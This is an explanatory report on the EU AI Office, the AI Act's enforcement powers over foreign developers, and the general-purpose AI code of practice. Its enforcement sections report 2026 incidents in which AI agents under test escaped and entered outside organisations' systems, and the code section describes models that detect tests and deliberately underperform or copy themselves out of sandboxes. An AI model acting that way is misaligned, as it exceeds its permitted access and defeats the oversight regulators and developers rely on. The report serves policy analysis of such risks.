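# How regional regulators and standards bodies lead international cooperation on AI safety

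## Regional regulators, standards bodies and soft law

In international cooperation on AI safety, governments and organisations acting for them work to keep the rules and tests for AI systems compatible across borders. A handful of companies develop the most capable models and sell them almost everywhere, but a government's laws ordinarily apply only in its own country. National governments do much of this work themselves, at summits and in bilateral deals. Regional bodies also do some of it: the European Union (EU), the European standards organisations, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Most of these bodies have instructions to promote "trustworthy AI", the policy term for AI that is lawful, safe, robust and respectful of rights, but few have any power outside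 their own territory.

A regional regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for a group of countries. The clearest example is the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The UK AI Security Institute is a national body and is larger than the AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the institute's staff at around 250 in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. But Britain then had no equivalent to the EU's law, which applies in 27 countries and which the AI Office can enforce, so the institute could study advanced models but had no statute to enforce against their makers. The United Nations includes nearly every state, but its General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, was not binding on governments or companies.

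A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by consensus. A standard might set out how to log an AI system's failures or measure its accuracy. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, write standards for Europe, and ISO and IEC write them for the world. CEN's members are national standards organisations rather than states, and many of the experts who draft its texts work for companies. Unlike a safety institute, a standards body does not test models. It also cannot fine anyone, and its standards matter to the extent that other people decide to use them.

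The statute behind the AI Office is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some practices outright, sets requirements for high-risk uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", handles many distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable of these models that can spread at scale and that affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's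 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The Act identifies the models concerned using a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training. In its questions and answers on these models, the European Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

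### Soft law and hard law

Hard law is binding, so a regulator or court can order a company that breaks it to stop or to pay. Soft law covers guidelines, codes, declarations and standards, which guide conduct but are not legally enforceable. Most regional bodies can produce only soft law on AI, so the effect of their texts depends largely on whether someone else later gives them legal force.

The most common way to make a voluntary standard binding is through a contract. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can require the supplier to follow a named standard, and can sue for breach of contract if the supplier doesn't. That contract binds one supplier for one sale, whereas a government procurement rule applies to many. If ministries may buy AI only from suppliers certified to the standard, every firm that wants to sell to them must get certified, including foreign firms.

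Legislators can also cite a text in the law. EU product law relies heavily on this. The Commission requests a European standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to this "harmonised standard" is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that its product meets the requirement.

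Courts can do something similar without legislation. In a negligence case, the judge asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable company would have taken (the standard of care), and a published code is useful evidence of what that care involves. If a developer skipped a test that its competitors had all agreed to run, the code may be used as evidence against it. This is the least predictable of the routes. It varies between legal systems, a judge may decide that the code required too little or too much, and courts can act only after someone has been harmed and sued.

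*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Act can also turn a company's voluntary promise into an enforceable duty. Before the Commission orders a provider to act, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding on that provider alone and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

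Delays in soft law can also delay hard law. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council of the EU wrote that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The same amendments loosened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

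### The AI Office's mandate

A public body's mandate is the set of tasks its founding text gives it, while its powers let it change what others must do. A body can have a broad mandate and no powers, and official descriptions of regional "leadership" on AI often cover only the mandate.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave the AI Office its mandate. The decision took effect that February, before the AI Act was law. In the preamble, the Commission wrote that the new structure should have "a global vocation" and that the EU needed expertise to help carry out international principles such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

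The operative articles are more carefully worded. Article 2 gives the Office the task of supporting the faster development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems that benefit society and the economy and add to the EU's competitiveness and growth. This is at least as much an industrial task as a safety task, and it concerns the EU's own economy. The decision does not define "trustworthy".

Article 7 requires the Office to contribute to the Commission's international cooperation on AI, both with non-EU countries and with international organisations. This includes advocating responsible stewardship of AI and promoting "the Union approach to trustworthy AI". The Office must also contribute to cooperation on regulation and governance, and help put international agreements on AI rules into practice, including by supporting member states. Under Article 2, it must coordinate with member states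 on this work and keep to the EU's agreed positions.

That authorises the Office's staff to explain the EU's rules to foreign ministries, sit in working groups, compare test methods with their counterparts abroad and help a member state apply a treaty. Under Article 3, the Office must also take international approaches into account when it helps others draw up codes of practice.

Article 7 does not authorise the Office to negotiate or sign treaties. The cooperation it covers is the Commission's, so the Office has no foreign policy of its own, and the preamble leaves the role of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps, unchanged. The Office cannot demand test results from foreign institutes or require foreign regulators to accept European ones. The article names no partners, sets no deadlines, and does not mention joint testing or sharing incident reports. The Office's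 international work also has no separate budget line. Any leverage the Office has over developers outside the EU comes from the AI Act and the enforcement tasks in Article 3, not from Article 7.

### Structure and staff

The AI Office is a directorate (CNECT A) within the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, rather than an independent agency, and DG CONNECT's annual management plan governs its work. The AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so the Act's references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission. When a company is fined under the Act, the Office investigates and helps to prepare the decision, but the Commission takes it.

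The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units in the Office: robotics and research excellence, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. International affairs has no unit of its own, although staff elsewhere in the Office also deal with foreign counterparts. Three outside bodies give advice: the AI Board, which brings together the member states; the Scientific Panel, which consists of 60 independent experts; and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, academia and civil society. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that in November 2026 the Board endorsed rules under which it will elect its chair for two years.

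The latest figure for the whole Office is more than 140 staff, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave to a member of the European Parliament in the months before enforcement began in August 2026. She counted over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Other counts from that summer differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people, and Politis reported 71 for the safety and compliance units together. If 71 is right, about half of the Office works on something other than enforcing the Act or overseeing advanced models.

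The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts to be filled during 2027, mainly in those two units and subject to the budget. Money has been tight from the start. In early 2024 the Commission planned for about 100 staff and told member states that it was not counting on extra funding in the EU's budget to 2027, according to Euronews (2024). When the Office launched that May, Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* reported a target of more than 140. The Office has therefore roughly reached the size that the Commission planned two years earlier, but its job has grown to include supervising AI systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms.

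Critics think this is too few. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Recruitment and money are both constraints. The Commission hires only EU citizens, while the UK institute told applicants it could take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Transformer reported starting budgets of £100 million for the British institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office. Headcount is a crude measure, because a small team with the power to compel answers may learn more than a large one without it. But the AI Office's small team has to enforce the law at home before it can spend time on foreign partners.

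### Three kinds of influence abroad

A regional body can affect what happens outside its region through legal power, agreement or imitation. These mechanisms work differently, and each requires different evidence.

Legal power reaches foreign companies that sell in the region. The AI Act's duties for model providers depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU, so they apply wherever the company has its head office. The Associated Press named OpenAI and DeepSeek among the firms that the Office would monitor, and noted that the EU can fine a company or cut off its access to the market (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). This kind of influence needs nobody's consent, but a company can avoid it by not offering a model in Europe. A foreign developer changing its behavior because of an EU order, or because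 it expected one, would be good evidence of this influence.

Agreement means working with other authorities. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists the forums where the Office represents the Commission: the OECD itself, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, ISO/IEC, and the group of government testing bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). This list is evidence of activity but of little else. Many agreements between authorities are administrative arrangements, which create no binding duties under international law, so either side can let one lapse without breaking any rule. Better evidence would be something the partners produced together and probably would not have produced separately, such as a joint test or a method that both then used.

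Imitation needs no contact. A legislature elsewhere copies the EU's rules, or a company applies them worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Scholars call this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. The European Commission plainly hopes for it, and its *AI Act* page presents the law as putting Europe in a position "to play a leading role globally". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer in 2025 that leading developers had shown interest in using the EU's code of practice as a worldwide baseline. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere can build on EU enforcement if it gives them useful information about models, but will gain nothing from paperwork. Imitation is also the easiest of the three to claim and the hardest to prove, because two countries may pass similar laws after starting from the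 same OECD principles or being alarmed by the same incident. Copied wording is better evidence than resemblance alone, and so is a statement by the drafters about where they got the text.

Success in one of these can make it harder for a regional body to succeed in another. The United States belongs to the Network, and the EU depends on its cooperation there. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irked President Trump.

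## The EU AI Office's powers over foreign AI companies

Under Article 2 of the AI Act, a company in California takes on a provider's duties once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This includes free products, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model or model weights that anyone can download. It also includes access through an API, which lets other companies' software send queries to a model on the provider's servers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope.

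A developer can also come under the Act when another company sells a product built on its model in the EU. Suppose the developer licenses a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, the developer then counts as the model's provider in the EU, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If the developer has ruled these out, the Canadian firm takes on the provider's duties. For finished AI systems, Article 2 goes further and covers foreign companies whose system produces output that people use in the EU, such as a firm in India that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Dutch employer.

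A provider from outside the EU must also appoint in writing an authorised representative inside the EU before placing a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documents for ten years, and passes them to the AI Office on request. The Office can write to the representative instead of the company. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

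The representative gives the Office someone in Europe to deal with, although Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler took those requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. He has an interest in this because he founded Prighter, which represents model providers.

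### From questions to fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A separate regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how a provider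 must grant access and how the Commission chooses its experts. That regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers it governs took effect.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. To recall a model that runs on its own servers, a provider would have to switch off European access. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, the provider probably could not comply in full.

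The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply only to the European market, so it cannot use them to stop a company from training a model in California or selling it in Brazil. An order to reduce a risk might have wider effects, because measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft also benefit people outside Europe.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The cap is €600 million for a firm with a turnover of €20 billion. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, where the two limits are equal, the cap is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

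These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a company can also be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to an information request or for refusing access to a model, even if it hasn't broken any safety rule.

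The Commission also has to be able to collect its fines. Courts in the member states can enforce them against a company's assets in the EU, but American courts do not ordinarily collect penalties for foreign governments. A company with paying customers across Europe therefore has a lot to lose by refusing to pay, much more than a lab that posts its model weights online for free and has no European business, though the Act covers both.

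### The first information requests

The duties on model providers had applied since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Mätzler describes the Office's supervision during that year as very cooperative. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that once the powers took effect, providers would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

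In its press release of 30 July, the European Commission announced a complaint tool, a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These may be important because, without them, the Office learns mostly what providers choose to tell it.

The first requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers, but she did not name the companies.

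The Commission asked labs one set of questions about safety and security and another about copyright and transparency, spokesman Thomas Regnier said. The security questions covered how labs protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they prevent a person or another AI system from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, which cited Euractiv's reporting. The Commission also asked what access labs give outside evaluators. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties.

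In opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The others were independent external testing and monitoring of models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

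The term "simple request" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company may ignore such a request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. To force an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. Under the AI Act, however, Article 91 obliges the provider or its representative to supply the information requested, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring the request, as Stan also noted. A "simple request" under the AI Act therefore has much of the force of a formal decision in a competition case. However, EU courts let companies in competition cases withhold answers that would amount to admitting a breach, and a model provider could ask for the same protection.

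### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the computer systems of outside organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies. Each had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

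It is not clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests in August. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, wrote in September that those requests had gone mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission had not said whether the two companies received them, and Virkkunen did not name either company in her speech in Dublin on 14 October. She said the Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

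In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response, according to a Rapporteur report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

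By the end of November the Commission had announced no findings, corrective measures or fines against either company. It had received information, though not all of it on time. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI told the Office about the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and later filed a report on another case. Regnier would not say when that report had arrived. Soares wrote that the Commission had admitted OpenAI filed no report on a May incident.

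By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, so the testing is weak evidence that the new powers led to access.

If either company now changes how it tests its agents, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the EU. On the day of Virkkunen's Dublin speech, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A company that has to answer both EU and US regulators might make a single fix to satisfy both.

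### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The summer incidents happened during testing, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market. If that exemption covers an agent that gets out of a test, the Commission may have no case.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, bases the argument for the exemption on two of the Act's definitions: models still in research or prototyping do not count as general-purpose models, and only a company that places a model on the market is a provider. The duties to document, test and secure a model and to report serious incidents fall on providers of general-purpose models, so on this reading a company that is still testing an unreleased model has none of them for that model.

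Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that its main concepts concern putting products on the market and into service. But he saw no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing.

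The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The best support for this position is the duties themselves, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover the period before release. Article 55 obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, and a company planning a training run usually knows this well before release. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

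A defender of the exemption can answer that the Act's assessment duties bind only companies that go on to release the model. A company that skips the assessment breaks the Act on the day it releases the model, and does not break it if the model is never released.

The difficult case is a model that the company never intends to sell. Andrš (2026) takes up this case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July incident. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It excludes a provider's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A lab that relies on an internal model to build its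 next commercial one might not meet those conditions.

The exemption looks weaker for a model that customers can already use. The Next Web reported that the models in the July incident included Sol, which it described as OpenAI's flagship. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider does with a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If one version is on sale in Europe, a test of another version from the same run would not be a test of an unreleased model. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, so how far this argument applies is unclear.

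By October the Commission was making a narrower claim. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared the model's escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

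The comparison is probably the weaker legal argument, though it is intuitive. Article 2 applies only if a company supplies a model to the market, and letting a model do damage there does not count as supplying it. The official's promise not to enforce during testing is also hard to reconcile with the position that the duties begin with pre-training.

A different route relies on the fact that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes. An agent inside another company's network has reached the real world, but an accident doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing very well, because the definition concerns temporary trials that someone sets up outside the laboratory to gather data.

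*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. The Act's drafters wanted to exempt scientific research but did not account for this practice. Academics may therefore be more exposed to liability than a lab that keeps its models private.

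The dispute affects more than these two investigations. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. (Herbosch is a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel.) If companies don't have to report incidents in testing, the Office will learn of them only when companies volunteer to report them or somebody else finds out.

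Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers would be of little use in these cases, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. It could still fine the company or order it to reduce the risk. But the Hugging Face incident took place in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. Although the company's duties already applied then, no court has decided whether the Commission can punish a breach that ended before its powers began.

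If the Commission loses, other EU law still applies to testing. Gori pointed to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He questioned whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company had done to prevent the loss of control. Legislators can also address the gap directly. An Illinois AI safety law explicitly lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, according to Huxiu, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

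### Criticism of the pace of enforcement

When the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable, Bertuzzi (2026) described the Commission as the world's most prominent regulator of AI. Nearly four months later, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its powers, requests for information. Soares reported that Risto Uuk called these requests a necessary first step but wrote that they were not enough to enforce the Act.

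Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a similar case in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to check claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

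OpenAI did not report the May incident, which researchers made public in September. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, wrote that experts on the panel were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. They also thought that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

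Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the law already allows the Office to get access to models, test them, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models. He thinks the Office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use these powers immediately.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that taking a model off the market would be enough, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or has shut down the model and now uses another. He would rather regulators spell out what they may require to prevent the next incident, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. He also suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the commitments they made when they signed the EU's code of practice.

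The Commission rejects the criticism that the law has no practical force. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. When journalists asked about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to slow development of the most advanced AI, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the rules.

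Some of the delay comes from the law itself, which requires the Commission to send a company preliminary findings, let it see the file and let it respond in writing before fining it. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long this can take. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. By comparison, four months is not slow. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a two-year case could end with a decision about a model no longer in use.

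Mätzler, who handles the requests on behalf of providers, is more positive than the critics and writes that the Office "has done its homework". This suggests that the Office asks competent questions, but it does not show that the Office could check the answers.

The Commission says it is expanding its resources. Politis reported that it was adding staff as enforcement began. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially for cybersecurity, aiming to have it running by 2027. If the Office carried out an Article 92 evaluation before then, it would have to rely on its small evaluation unit, any outside experts it appointed, and whatever help ENISA could give.

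## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models little detail on how to meet their duties, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies it. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have the duties it explains, and the Commission can now fine them for neglecting those duties.

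### Drafting the code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Nine of the experts led the work on the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chairs of its three working groups were Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who works at Stanford. Several vice-chairs also worked at British or American institutions. American companies took part too, including OpenAI, which noted its participation in a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024).

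The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. They worked fast, and in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. The final text was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). That left companies about three weeks before their duties began.

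Some changes during drafting favoured companies. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators that earlier versions had used to measure compliance. The Commission noted that this draft had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final chapter has ten. The difference is a crude measure of how much the drafters gave up, because they could merge commitments without weakening them.

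Other changes made the code stricter. Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments, as rightsholders would have wanted. The third draft had left risks to fundamental rights on a list that companies could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final text requires signatories to draw on such a list when identifying risks, although they still decide which ones count as systemic. Governments also lobbied, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft.

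The drafters explained their changes only in general terms, so it is hard to trace any one edit to a particular lobby. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement that accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. They still called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

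### From risk framework to incident report

Under the safety chapter, a company that plans to train a new flagship model needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses risks, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate.

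Each signatory then identifies the risks. It must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also looks for others, considering relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and any initiative that the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the Network. It writes scenarios for how each risk could arise, and gives the AI Office a description of the process and the reasons for its conclusions.

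Evaluation requires the most evidence. The company's tests must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The required standard therefore rises as the field improves, without anyone amending the code. Testers must try at least as hard as the relevant criminals would to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must hand over all the results needed to understand the risks, explain its scoring, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask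 for more.

Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and adds a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the risk meets these criteria. It justifies its decision in detail and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The chapter sets no common limit, so two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

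If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and assess the model again. Safeguards must hold up against deliberate attempts to break them, and the company must report their limitations. The company also names the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include an outside group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and insiders, including AI models as well as staff. The company has to include state hackers only if it expects them. One security measure is to run models inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

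Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release. The company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the chapter came out. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Otherwise, it attaches any available reports from the evaluators. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than an accepted one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

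The company puts all of this into a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can release the model without waiting.

The deadlines for incident reports run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. A root-cause analysis is due no later than 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

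OpenAI signed the code and filed no report on the incident of May 2026. Whether it broke its commitment depends on whether the incident was serious enough to require a report and whether the commitment covers testing. The code is clearer than the Act about testing. Signatories agree to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code says includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot add to the duties in the Act, so this does not settle what the Commission may punish.

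Signatories must also say who inside the company oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risk. More than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed how to interpret this commitment and offered a checklist. This suggests that parts of the text are too open-ended for companies to apply without help.

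### What signing changes legally

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, so a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently.

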